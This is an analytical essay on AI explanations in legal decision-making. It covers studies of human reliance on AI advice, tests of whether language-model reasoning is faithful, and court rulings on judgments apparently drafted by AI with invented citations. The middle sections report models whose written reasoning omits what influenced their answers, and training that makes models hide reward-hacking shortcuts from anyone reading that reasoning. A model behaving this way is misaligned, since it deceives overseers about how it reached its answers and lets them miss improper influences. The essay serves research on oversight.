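An explanation helps people check a system if it leads them to follow wrong advice less often without rejecting too much right advice. If they follow both kinds of advice more often, the explanation has only made the system more persuasive.

Early experiments were discouraging. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that people accepted advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but were no more accurate. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed people how much each factor had contributed to a prediction of someone's income. According to *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), these explanations had no significant effect on trust and could make decisions less accurate.

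A more recent experiment shows how an average can hide a problem with explanations. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 cases each and asked them to choose a drug from five options. The students first divided 100 percentage points among the options, then revised their answer after seeing a language model's advice, which was right about 73% of the time. Some saw only the advice, while others also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning.

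The reasoning raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. The net effect was

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ +3.3 points.

So the explanations helped on average, mainly because the advice was usually right. If both effects stayed the same, explanations would add only 0.7 points for a tool that was right half the time. Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, another version of the paper, reports effects of 4.3 and −4.6 points, which would reduce the overall net gain to about 1.9 points.

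Explanations of wrong recommendations did more harm when the system stated its uncertainty, as in "70% B, 30% A" (6.6 points), than when it gave a flat recommendation (3.1 points). Capable students who were suitably unsure of themselves lost the most when the system was wrong, at 12.4 points. The explanations sounded equally convincing whether the advice was right or wrong, so the students could not tell good advice from bad by how well it was explained.

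In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations also made people rely on a system more, largely when it was wrong, and overall accuracy did not improve. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports small gains of 2.1 and 3.8 points in appropriate reliance, which means following right advice or rejecting wrong advice. But it found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

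*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides a good counterexample, using questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. People who saw only the system's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and recovered from its mistakes 27.5% of the time. With an explanation from a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. A useful explanation should raise both, though people still failed to recover from more than half of the system's mistakes.

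An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test the argument, which may be why explanations worked there. The same could be true of the mazes in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*. People relied less on wrong solutions when highlighting showed the proposed route crossing a barrier, especially in the hardest mazes, because they could spot the error without solving the maze. In a separate online experiment with 200 people, explanations that listed factors reduced overreliance only for easy decisions, where people could more or less work out the answer themselves.

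A judge can catch a wrong input to a risk score far more easily than a wrong prediction. If the score sheet lists two points for a missed hearing, the judge can look up whether the defendant missed one, but nothing in the file will settle whether the defendant will miss the next one.

Courts also cannot rely on people to notice which explanations help. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) tested whether explanations helped people predict what a detector would decide. Participants rated LIME the most useful of three methods, but their predictions got 13% worse after they saw its explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found inflated confidence among 37 people using different versions of Shapley values. Five were professional fraud analysts and many others knew the technique well, so inexperience does not fully explain the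 inflated confidence.

### What judges and lawyers made of explanations

Researchers gave eight sitting American state judges recommendations from a pretrial score, along with counterfactuals, and asked them to think aloud. At first the judges mistook the hypothetical changes in the counterfactuals for real facts about the defendant. Once they understood, they ignored the counterfactuals because their job was to decide about the actual person in court.

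That is a sensible objection, since A is 22 and cannot change that. But a judge who dismisses the counterfactual about age also loses the quickest way to learn that the label depends on age. Eight judges are too few to show how common this reaction is, and training might change it.

State and colleagues asked legal experts about explanations of a bank's refusal of credit. Nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. They saw SHAP charts, counterfactuals and short if-then rules, and most found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. A small majority thought the counterfactuals would help a customer contest the refusal, but the group considered them inadequate for checking whether it was lawful and fair. One expert wrote that a counterfactual seemed "great to make a customer happy" but no help in assessing discrimination.

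Some of the refusals were mistakes, since the customer would have repaid, but this made little difference to the experts' answers. They were judging the explanations as legal documents, so the study doesn't measure how well lawyers catch errors.

The most promising results in a legal task come from a system that points to evidence in the file. American courts grant default judgments when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, and staff have only a few minutes to check each request. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 100 debt cases in which a California court had granted a default judgment. Four had defects serious enough that the court should have refused the request.

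Their assistant uses a language model to check each legal requirement. It first extracts quotations and tables from the file, then looks for them in the original documents and discards any it can't find. It writes a recommendation only after this check, with links to the remaining passages. A reader who doubts that the last payment fell within the time limit can click through to the page with the date.

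The researchers had 66 law students review 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. With it, they got 4.9 percentage points more of the requirements right and took about a quarter less time. On the date of last payment, students alone were right 78% of the time, the assistant alone 86%, and students with the assistant 88%, so the students must have corrected some of its mistakes. On whether the sum requested matched the original complaint, the assistant alone scored 93%, but students scored 90% with or without it.

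Nobody tested the assistant without its explanations, so the gain could have come from the recommendations alone. The students were also new to the work and used the system for only an afternoon. Developers could still apply the idea to risk scores by linking each recorded fact to its source. A's sheet would link the two points for a missed hearing to the court record, and the lawyer could see at once whether the entry belonged to somebody else.

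### Warning people about bias

Daish and colleagues tried a different kind of explanation in an experiment on parole. A chart shows how biased the system is overall against an ethnic group, and how much each type of information contributes to that bias. It doesn't explain why the system recommended refusing parole to a particular person.

The researchers recruited 48 laypeople in the United States, half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women. Each person decided parole cases without help, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus the chart. The order varied between participants. The cases came from the Broward County data, but the researchers copied criminal histories across race and sex so that neither predicted reoffending. Half the candidates had reoffended. The recommendations and charts were simulated, and the recommendations were right half the time.

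| Measure | Alone | With AI advice | With AI advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap in accuracy between men and women | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Refusals that were correct | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
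| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |

The first row of the table gives a reason to doubt Daish and colleagues' conclusion that the charts made decisions fairer. When people decided alone, they saw four Black and four white candidates, so one mistake moved the racial gap by 25 points. With the chart they saw sixteen of each, so one mistake moved it by about 6. Someone with no bias who got 60% of cases right would show average gaps of roughly 27, 19 and 14 points by luck, which are close to the reported figures. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but an experiment with equal numbers would be much more convincing.

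The improvement in refusals is also hard to interpret. Because half the candidates reoffended and people were right 60% of the time, more than half of all refusals must have been correct even when people decided alone. The reported average is lower, at 45.3%, probably because the researchers averaged individual rates, including those of people who refused very few candidates.

The chart did not significantly reduce agreement with the AI, and participants found the system harder to use with it. Warning people about bias may still be worthwhile. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), people acting as lenders were more likely to override an AI when explanations revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A judge who mainly wants protection from blame might also ask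 for the score and avoid the explanation.

### Would a good justification be enough?

All of these methods try to show what produced an output. Kontiainen and colleagues ask whether the law needs that or a legal justification for the decision, and they point out that a defendant and an appeal court may need different things.

The legal philosopher Bartosz Brożek and colleagues (2023) favor justification. They argue that people know far more about how an algorithm works in general than about how a judge's mind works, yet accept the judge's decisions. Brożek and colleagues think algorithms trouble people mainly because a machine making decisions seems strange and its results can be unexpected. In their view, people mostly make decisions unconsciously, and the reasons follow afterwards. If the law accepts that from judges, it should accept a sound justification for a machine's result, however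 the result was produced, at least when the machine performs no worse than people.

One proposed system has two parts. The first learns from past cases and suggests a result. The second uses formal legal logic to work backwards from that result to facts and rules that would justify it. If it can't find a justification, the system rejects or changes the result. This is a real safeguard, and more than a risk score offers now. It also resembles how appeal courts review a judge's stated grounds.

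The proposal falls short in Person A's case. Suppose the first part recommends detention, and A's age is the deciding factor. The second part looks for grounds and finds the pending charge and the missed hearing. Both are true and legally relevant, so the justification passes. The same justification is available for a 40-year-old with the same pending charge and missed hearing, but the system never looks for it, because this person has only 3 points and the first part recommends release. The two people differ only in age, yet the justification for detaining A does not mention it.

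Brożek and colleagues could correctly answer that a human judge might do the same thing and nobody would find out, and Liu and Li's experiments suggest that this happens. But the new trial in *Teskey* suggests that courts sometimes care where a decision came from. A justification that shows the law permits A's detention can't show that the court would have treated an older person with the same record in the same way. A tester could check this with a machine by changing A's age.

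## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Suppose the judge in Person A's case pastes the file into a language model and asks whether the law permits detention. The reply recommends detaining A, sets out the legal test and applies it to the missed hearing and the pending charge. Many current models also write out pages of reasoning before they answer. Unlike a risk score, which gives the judge only a number, this text seems to show the steps that led to the recommendation.

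Linna and Linna (2025) argue in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that every step of a legal decision must be justifiable and open to scrutiny by the parties, the appeal courts and the public. They can scrutinise the reasoning a language model writes out, but it may differ from the steps that produced the answer.

### What stays off the screen

The judge's question is only part of the model's input. The company running the service usually puts instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's text. These can set a role, a tone or topics to avoid, and users normally don't see them. If the company told the model to be cautious about recommending release, A's judge might see a cautious answer without knowing about the instruction.

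Changing only the role assigned to a language model can change its ruling. In *Judge AI*, the experiment with a war-crimes appeal, researchers first told GPT that it was an appeals judge and later told it to act as a legal scholar and assess whether the trial court had been right. When precedent pointed to reversal, GPT disagreed with the trial court much more often as a scholar than as a judge, although the law and the facts were the same.

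Legal services often also add documents to the prompt. A search program picks the passages that best match the question from a collection of statutes and judgments and passes them to the model. If the search misses a ruling that excuses defendants who were in hospital, the draft may be well argued and still wrong, and a list of its sources won't show the omission. Courts generally have to apply the law in force when the events happened, so a passage from another version of the law can also make the draft wrong. Linna and Linna also doubt that such searches help much with evidence, since a library of legal texts can't establish where somebody was on a particular day.

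More information is lost when documents are too long for the model to read at once. GPT-4o, the model in the main *Judge AI* experiment, could take in 128,000 tokens at a time, but the trial judgments averaged about 229,000. The researchers therefore had GPT summarise the judgments and precedents, and then rule on the summaries. They disclosed this, but a commercial service could do the same without telling the judge, who wouldn't know which paragraphs the summaries had left out.

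Providers may also withhold a model's full written reasoning. A developer's complaint on Google's forum, *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, describes how Google replaced the visible reasoning of its Gemini models with a summary and left the original available only in encrypted form. The developer suspected that Google wanted to stop competitors from learning from the original, an understandable commercial motive. But even if the original included a decisive detail, the summary may omit it.

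### Why the full working may not be enough

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer and can influence it, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do. But the original prompt is still in the input, so a detail in A's file can affect the recommendation through the model's internal calculations without appearing in the written reasoning. The prompt may also lead the model to one answer from the start, so that most of the written reasoning only adds support for it.

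Researchers can partly observe how a model reaches its answer by estimating, from its internal numbers, which answer it is most likely to give at each step. Wenkai Li and colleagues did this in 2026 for nine models on seven sets of general problems. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) reports that the estimated answer matched the answer in the text on only 61.9% of steps. Also in 2026, Oleg Somov and colleagues altered the intermediate reasoning steps and found that models' answers often stayed the same.

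Training can make a model more likely to write reasoning that doesn't show how it reached its answer. *JPO* (2026) describes a system that is trained on worked examples to predict criminal judgments. A "teacher" model writes the examples after being given both the case and the court's decision. *JPO* warns that a model trained on them may learn to write plausible support for a known result.

### Adding a cue

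The standard test of whether a model's reasoning is faithful is to add something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes a well-known version that Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. They rearranged the multiple-choice examples in the prompt so that the correct answer always came first. This pattern drew models towards wrong answers on new questions, and their explanations changed to support those answers.

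A tester could try the same thing with bail. Suppose a model reads 100 invented files and recommends release in 70 of them. The tester runs those 70 again with one extra sentence from the judge: "I am inclined to detain." A judge's leaning is not evidence about the defendant, so the recommendations should stay the same. Suppose 20 of them switch to detention, and the reasoning mentions the judge's remark in only 5. The rate of acknowledgement is then

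5 / 20 = 25%.

In the other 15 cases, the judge would mistake a paragraph about missed hearings and pending charges for independent support, when the model had restated the judge's own opinion in legal language.

The tester also needs a control, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If 4 recommendations would switch when the 70 files are run again unchanged, about 4 of the 20 switches may have nothing to do with the remark. In those cases, leaving the remark out of the written reasoning would not be a fault.

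The invented figure of 25% is realistic for models from early 2025. That year, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints to the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, the hint appeared in the written reasoning 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1.

These figures may not carry over to newer models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the leading models are less and less influenced by such cues, and that each test covers only one kind of influence. Using a different test, the paper finds that a model's explanation helps to predict its answers to related questions. If a model attributes A's detention to the missed hearing, for instance, it should be more likely to recommend release when the missed hearing is removed from the facts. A defence lawyer could use such an explanation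 even if it was incomplete. But an explanation that predicts most of a model's behaviour can still omit an improper influence, which is what the lawyer most needs to know about.

### Training the reasoning itself

Training can also remove signs of an influence from a model's written reasoning while the influence still affects the answer. Developers train models partly by grading their attempts at tasks, and a model may learn to earn a good grade through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning.

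Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results in which words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. In its reasoning, it mentioned about 89 of the original 100 and about 80 of the later 126, so the number it left out rose from about 11 to 46. Somebody who checked only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking slightly fewer shortcuts.

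In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the drop. It was a small run, and Google did not use it for any released model.

A well-meaning supplier of legal software could put similar pressure on a drafting model by penalising it whenever its reasoning mentions a defendant's ethnicity. The mentions would probably become rarer, but ethnicity might still affect the model's recommendations, and reviewers would have lost the easiest way to notice.

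### Changing the facts or the law

A tester can change one fact in a legal case and compare the outcomes and stated grounds in the model's two drafts. Suppose changing only the defendant's surname moves the recommendation from release to detention. If both drafts cite the same missed hearing and pending charge in the same terms, those grounds can't explain the difference. The grounds might instead change with the outcome, so that a single missed hearing is minor in one draft and proof of unreliability in the other. Each draft would look coherent alone, and a judge would normally see only one.

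Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, test models with edits that should not affect a ruling, such as changing the defendant's wealth or rewording the facts, and edits that should, such as changing an intentional act to a negligent one. They find that existing legal models are systematically sensitive to irrelevant changes and often cannot tell similar offences apart.

Their measure for relevant changes counts any change in the ruling, even one in the wrong direction. *JPO* uses a stricter measure. Its legal collaborators edited one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 criminal cases and checked whether the cited article, charge or sentence changed as expected under the law. The paper treats a high rate of expected changes as evidence that the reasoning drives the prediction. This slightly overstates what the test shows, because the drug quantity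 could change the sentence directly while the reasoning only reports it.

These tests depend on careful editing, because a comparison means little if, for example, A's old surname is still in the police report. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) used GPT-4o to write its altered questions and checked a sample of 50 from each experiment. In a few, the model had changed a fact in one place but not another, or had changed something else as well.

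Sadhu and colleagues tested seven openly available models, including one trained for legal reasoning, by changing the law while keeping the facts the same. The models had to name the authority behind each verdict. In one example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. That may violate Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but it does not obviously engage Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment. A model applying the named article would probably find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

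| Task | What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights cases | Article 8 to Article 3 | 31.0–58.6% |
| US Supreme Court cases, by subject | Criminal procedure to economic activity | 30.0–76.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | One contractual obligation to another | 43.3–50.0% |
| Choosing what a precedent decided | The precedent's name to "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% |

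The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers, but their verdicts appeared to depend on that authority much less reliably. The results overstate this gap, because half of the human rights cases involved no violation of Article 8, and a model that correctly found no violation of either article had no reason to change its verdict. If none of the 30 cases violated Article 3, a perfect model would have changed only half of its verdicts.

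Twelve of the confidentiality cases give a cleaner comparison, because the correct answers to the two questions differ. Each model changed its verdict in between six and eight of them. Even that doesn't prove that the models ignored the contract. A model that got each question right 75% of the time, with unrelated errors, would change its verdict in

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

of such cases, which is close to what the researchers found. The test can't distinguish a model that disregards a clause from one that misreads it. For a judge deciding whether to trust the citation, that distinction may not matter much.

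The "Doe v. Roe" result is the least worrying, because the name of a case has no legal content of its own and the rest of the excerpt may have contained enough to identify the right answer. Rewording the question changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts in the human rights cases where the researchers tried it, which is more than one would like. Most of the results come from about 30 cases per model, and the models were much smaller than the strongest ones available in 2026.

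### A war-crimes appeal, a hundred times over

*Judge AI* allows a comparison with human judges. It uses materials from the appeal of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief convicted of aiding crimes against Muslim civilians in Bosnia. The legal issue was whether someone can be guilty of aiding a crime without specifically directing the help towards it.

Spamann and Klöhn had created four versions of the case for their experiment with American federal judges. In two of them the defendant was Ante Horvat, who regretted the war's violence and later worked for reconciliation. In the others he was Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal. Each version came with one earlier ruling. One ruling held that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, and the other held that it was required, which supported reversal. The *Judge AI* researchers put each version to GPT-4o 25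 times. The differences they report between the groups give these rates:

| Earlier ruling supports | Defendant | GPT-4o upheld conviction | Judges upheld it | Students upheld it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT and the students responded to the earlier ruling and hardly at all to the defendant's character, while the judges did roughly the opposite. Only 31 judges took part across the four versions, so two or three of them could have changed some of the judges' percentages a lot. The 100 GPT rulings are repeated answers from one model, and 24 of them changed when the researchers later reran the prompts with the same settings.

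GPT's explanations seem only partly faithful to how it reached its decisions. They almost always cited precedent, which did affect those decisions, but when the earlier ruling supported reversal, GPT still upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of its runs. The researchers suspect that GPT generally leans towards upholding convictions, perhaps because appeal courts usually do, and a legal opinion would be unlikely to give that as a reason.

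Their other prompts give more reason to doubt the explanations. When they told GPT to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, precedent no longer affected its decisions, yet 89% of its explanations still cited precedent. They also gave GPT Horvat's case with the ruling that supported conviction, and told it to decide the case according to five legal philosophies. It upheld the conviction every time and changed its justification to fit the philosophy. As a "realist", for example, it defended the conviction with remarks about modern warfare and accountability.

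The legal-scholar prompt comes closest to a cue test. With that prompt, GPT agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, the reverse of the judges' pattern, but its explanations never mentioned sympathy. The researchers tried several prompts, so this effect could be due to chance. If it is real, a reader of the explanations would have missed it. When the researchers asked for a decision without an explanation, the results were much the same as in the main experiment, so GPT evidently did not need to write an explanation to produce that pattern of rulings.

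Newer models mostly resembled the students too, although a few responded to the defendant's character, and not always in the same direction. The summaries in GPT-4o's input probably didn't cause the difference. The researchers suggest that these may have left out subtle cues about character, but by their own account those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

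Following precedent closely may still be a virtue. The paper argues that GPT is unlikely to be the better judge, because the same reasoning would make students better judges than professionals. Some readers may accept that implication for a narrow question on which character should not count. But the rulings show only that the outcome varied with precedent, and they can't establish that GPT reached it by following the argument in its paragraph.

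### Would a perfect prediction be a judgment?

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that an AI system should not replace a judge even if it always predicted what a good judge would decide. Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines two creatures. A Martian knows the position of every particle and can calculate what ink a judge would put on the page. A "syntax monster" predicts the same words from patterns in earlier texts. Both order Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, in exactly the words a human judge would have used.

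When Tom asks why he has to pay, the Martian's true answer is about particles and the monster's is about patterns of characters. Neither could justify the order, because neither concerns what Tom owes. A human judge's reason might be a bad one, but it would at least be the kind that could justify an order. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's standard is very low, and even mechanically following a rule would meet it. A market forecast doesn't have to meet this standard, because people only need it to be accurate. By that logic, a risk score could be acceptable as a forecast, but the advice "do not release" would still need a legal ground.

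The law professor Eugene Volokh disagrees. He thinks that once AI judges write persuasive legal arguments, we will have little reason to prefer human judges for most legal questions. He deliberately asks for reasons that support the decision, not an account of how the system reached it. Brożek and colleagues defend algorithms on similar grounds. This argument has some force, because appeal courts also test only the stated reasons.

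Ebrahimi Afrouzi's best answer concerns cases in which good reasons support more than one result. In those cases, an outcome is right partly because it came from a defensible process, and reasons added later can't supply that process. In Person A's case, a model can write a respectable draft for detention and another for release, so the quality of the draft A receives doesn't explain why A received that one. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also argues, less convincingly, that the AI is redundant if a human must decide every case afresh to justify the result. This argument is weaker because checking an argument may take less time than constructing it, even if a tired judge checks it badly.

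The premise that every such system works only by correlation, and so can't base a decision on a rule, is more doubtful. Ebrahimi Afrouzi defends human judges by locating their reasoning at a higher level than the activity of neurons. A critic could ask whether a model's calculations also have a level at which they apply the rule. Tests that change the law or a decisive fact can provide some evidence, but a learned correlation could pass many of them. Human juries also pose a problem for the argument because they give no reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls this objection powerful and suggests that findings of fact may not need a normative ground, which would leave room for AI jurors.

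Chen and colleagues have built LexGuard, a system in which language models acting for the prosecution and the defence extract facts and propose offences. A separate program then checks those facts against a formal version of each statute and rejects any offence whose conditions they don't meet. At that step, the stated ground does produce the result, and this seems to meet Ebrahimi Afrouzi's standard. But language models still select the facts and help to translate the statutes into formal versions. If a bail version of the system extracted "missed a hearing" from A's file but left out "was in hospital", it would apply the correct rule to incomplete facts.

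## Can an appeal court review reasons that a machine may have written?

When a judge pastes a language model's draft into a judgment and signs it, the result looks like any other judgment. The parties and the appeal court can read the reasons, but they can't see whether the judge worked them out, corrected a draft or hardly read it. Between October 2025 and October 2026, courts in Argentina, South Africa and the United States dealt with judgments that were written this way or strongly suspected to be, and they disagreed about how much the origin of the reasons matters.

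### "Ready to copy and paste"

In November 2023 somebody broke a window of a flat in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, and took 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. A single judge convicted Raúl Payalef of the robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The evidence came mainly from neighbourhood security cameras. A police officer who had watched the footage said he recognised Payalef. An expert found that the man on film looked very much like him, although the images were too poor for a full comparison. Payalef's witnesses said he was at work in another town.

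The defence tried to have both pieces of evidence excluded because it had never been able to check a formal record of how the police extracted the footage, and because the expert's report bore a later date than the defence had been told to expect. The judge rejected both objections in part IV of the judgment. Just above part IV, nobody had deleted a line introducing it as point IV, re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste ("listo para copiar y pegar").

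Payalef's lawyer appealed on the evidence and the sentence. The appeal judges found the line themselves when they read part IV to see how the trial judge had answered the objections. On 15 October 2025 the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge. Each of the three appeal judges wrote an opinion.

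Judge Carina Estefanía thought the trial judge had at least failed to supervise the tool, since he signed the judgment with the line still in it. She also saw signs that he had delegated the decision. Part IV ends with the remark that he had accepted both pieces of evidence for the assessment in "the following pages", which had supported his decision. To her this read as though he had weighed the evidence before deciding whether he was allowed to use it, but it may only be clumsy drafting.

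Judge Martín Zacchino was more cautious about the line, because Chubut's rules let judges use generative AI under human control. He was troubled that he could not tell whether the trial judge had asked an assistant to tidy his own text or had typed in some facts and let the program devise the legal answer. Zacchino examined the line almost word by word. He reasoned that re-editing could be harmless, but that removing the citations kept readers from finding the sources of the reasoning or checking that they were real. The words about copying and pasting did not show how much of the judgment had come from the machine. The trial judge had not disclosed which program he used, what instructions he gave it or what data he entered.

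Judge Hernán Dal Verme treated reasons of unknown origin as bare assertion, which the province's code of procedure does not accept as reasons. He considered whether the trial judge's oral verdict could save the judgment, but the only reasoning he found there was a remark that both pieces of evidence were valid. He also asked whether the program had access to Payalef's earlier convictions for property crimes, and whether this had biased its assessment of the evidence. A tester could try to answer that by running the same request with and without the convictions, but would need the original prompt and the name of the model, and the appeal judges had neither.

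The line shows that an assistant produced the final wording of part IV, but not who decided that the evidence was admissible. The word "re-edited" even suggests an earlier version, which the judge may have written himself. The appeal judges knew this, but argued that the uncertainty was enough, because if nobody can tell whether a judge reasoned, the defendant has nothing he can properly attack.

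The Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel could also have relied on a more ordinary objection, which Zacchino put in a footnote. Part IV describes the video evidence as "presented and reproduced", but the prosecution never played it at the trial, and the defence had complained about this. A false statement about what happened in the courtroom is a defect in the reasons whoever wrote them, and the appeal judges could have checked it without any theory about AI. A program working from a file also seems more likely to make this mistake than someone who sat through the trial.

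### Secret deliberation

The prosecutors appealed, and on 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, restored the judgment in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It started from the code of procedure, which allows a court to annul only where an irregularity affects a constitutional guarantee or concretely harms a party, and uncertainty about how a judge produced a decision does not meet either condition.

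The five judges then distinguished deliberating from giving reasons. Deliberation is secret and includes reading scholarship, exchanging ideas with colleagues and using tools, "technological or not". A judge does not have to account for the materials he used or discarded. The five judges thought that requiring him to do so would harm his independence. An appeal court may review whether his published reasons are rational, sufficient and consistent. Chubut's rules on AI still bind him, but breaking them does not by itself void a judgment.

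This left open whether Payalef's conviction was sound. The case went back to the appeal court for different judges to decide the grounds his lawyer had originally raised. They can still find that part IV answers the defence badly, but they cannot annul it merely because they can't tell how the judge arrived at it.

Most of this fits what appeal courts do elsewhere. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *R.E.M.* that a judge need not retrace his thinking in the reasons, and few people would want a retrial whenever a stray line is left in a document. A retrial here would also have given the defendant a large advantage because of his judge's careless drafting, since the appeal judges had barred the prosecution from showing the videos it had failed to play the first time.

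But the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut also insisted that human control over AI must be real and critical, and must come before the judge issues the decision. By the court's own account of deliberation, no appeal court can find out whether that happened. Requiring proof of concrete harm creates the same problem. Payalef lost his objection to the missing police records partly because he could not show how their absence had hurt him, and he lost his retrial because nobody could show how the program had hurt him. Both times, he would have needed the missing information to prove the harm.

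The court's best answer is to treat the trial judge's conduct as a disciplinary matter. The first appeal judges had sent it the papers so that it could investigate that conduct, and an investigator may be able to ask questions that an appeal court can't. Separating the judge's conduct from the validity of the judgment is a respectable solution, familiar to lawyers from other kinds of misconduct. But it does little for a man serving a sentence if the investigation finds that no judge ever considered his objections.

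### A case about a Volkswagen

The South African dispute was over school fees. A divorced father wanted to move two children from a private school to a public one, and an acting judge, a lawyer sitting temporarily, refused. In a later judgment, he ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father tried to appeal. The father had an automatic right to challenge that second order. Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers told the court that many of the legal authorities cited for the order were wrong. The other side agreed, and a librarian of the Johannesburg Society of Advocates confirmed it.

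The errors were of very different kinds:

| What the acting judge cited | What a reader finds |
|---|---|
| *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, in five paragraphs | No such case |
| A passage from *Ntlemeza v Helen Suzman Foundation* | A real case, but the words come from other judgments |
| *Tyte Security Services*, with a reference number | A real case, but the number belongs to *Masako v Masako* |
| *Knoop v Gupta*, at page 88 of a law report | The wrong one of two real judgments with that name |

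Any hurried lawyer could confuse two judgments with the same name, but it's much harder to see how someone reading law reports would come across *Lubbe*. In some places the acting judge also attributed his references to the mother's junior barrister, who had supplied none of the wrong ones.

All three appeal judges upheld the order on 31 July 2026. Wright (2026), with Judge Mahosi agreeing, thought the order plainly right because taking the children out of school during the year would harm them and the father could easily pay. Wright saw no need to "enter the lists about AI". He could leave that issue aside partly because the father's own lawyers accepted that the errors did not make the judgment void.

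Judge Opperman agreed with the result but thought the possible use of AI should be discussed openly. In a separate opinion, published with Wright's, she called AI the most plausible explanation for at least the *Lubbe* reference. She made no finding that the acting judge had used it. He had not had a chance to respond, and she thought it would be improper to ask him privately, without involving the parties.

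She based her argument on the constitutional right to have a court decide a dispute by applying the law. Invented cases are not law, she wrote, because other people must be able to find and check a legal source. A judgment must also reflect the judge's considered view and not come from a process in which "the genesis of the conclusion remains concealed or obscure". She would have held that the father's right had been infringed if she had been able to conclude that the reasoning came from AI and that a machine was the true decision-maker.

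Anybody with a law library can test the first of these requirements. The judges in Esquel could not test the second, and Opperman had no better way to do so. Instead, she considered the mother's application herself, applied real authorities to the facts and arrived at the same order. She also sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, for an investigation of the acting judge.

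Opperman quoted a much stricter ruling that the Supreme Court of India had given four weeks earlier, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*. A tribunal had relied on invented precedents, and an appeal tribunal had confirmed its decision. The Supreme Court sent the case back, calling such a decision "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the false material had influenced the outcome.

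The Indian rule is easy to apply because a court only has to check whether the precedents exist, not who or what invented them or how much they mattered. It also gives judges a strong incentive to check the cases they cite. But it can punish the wrong people. If the Johannesburg court had followed it and sent the case back, two children's schooling would have been thrown into doubt again over citations that made no difference to the outcome. A court applying the rule would also miss a judgment written entirely by a model if the cases it cited were real.

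### The order that left the docket

The false material in the American case was harder to explain away. Teachers, students and others had sued to stop a Mississippi law, House Bill 1193, that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July 2025 the federal judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order against it. The appeal court later found that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case, quoted four phrases that are not in the law, and relied on declarations from four people who are nowhere in the record (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

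The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. The next day Wingate replaced the order on the public docket with a corrected version, also dated 20 July. When the state asked him to restore the original alongside it, he refused and called the mistakes "clerical".

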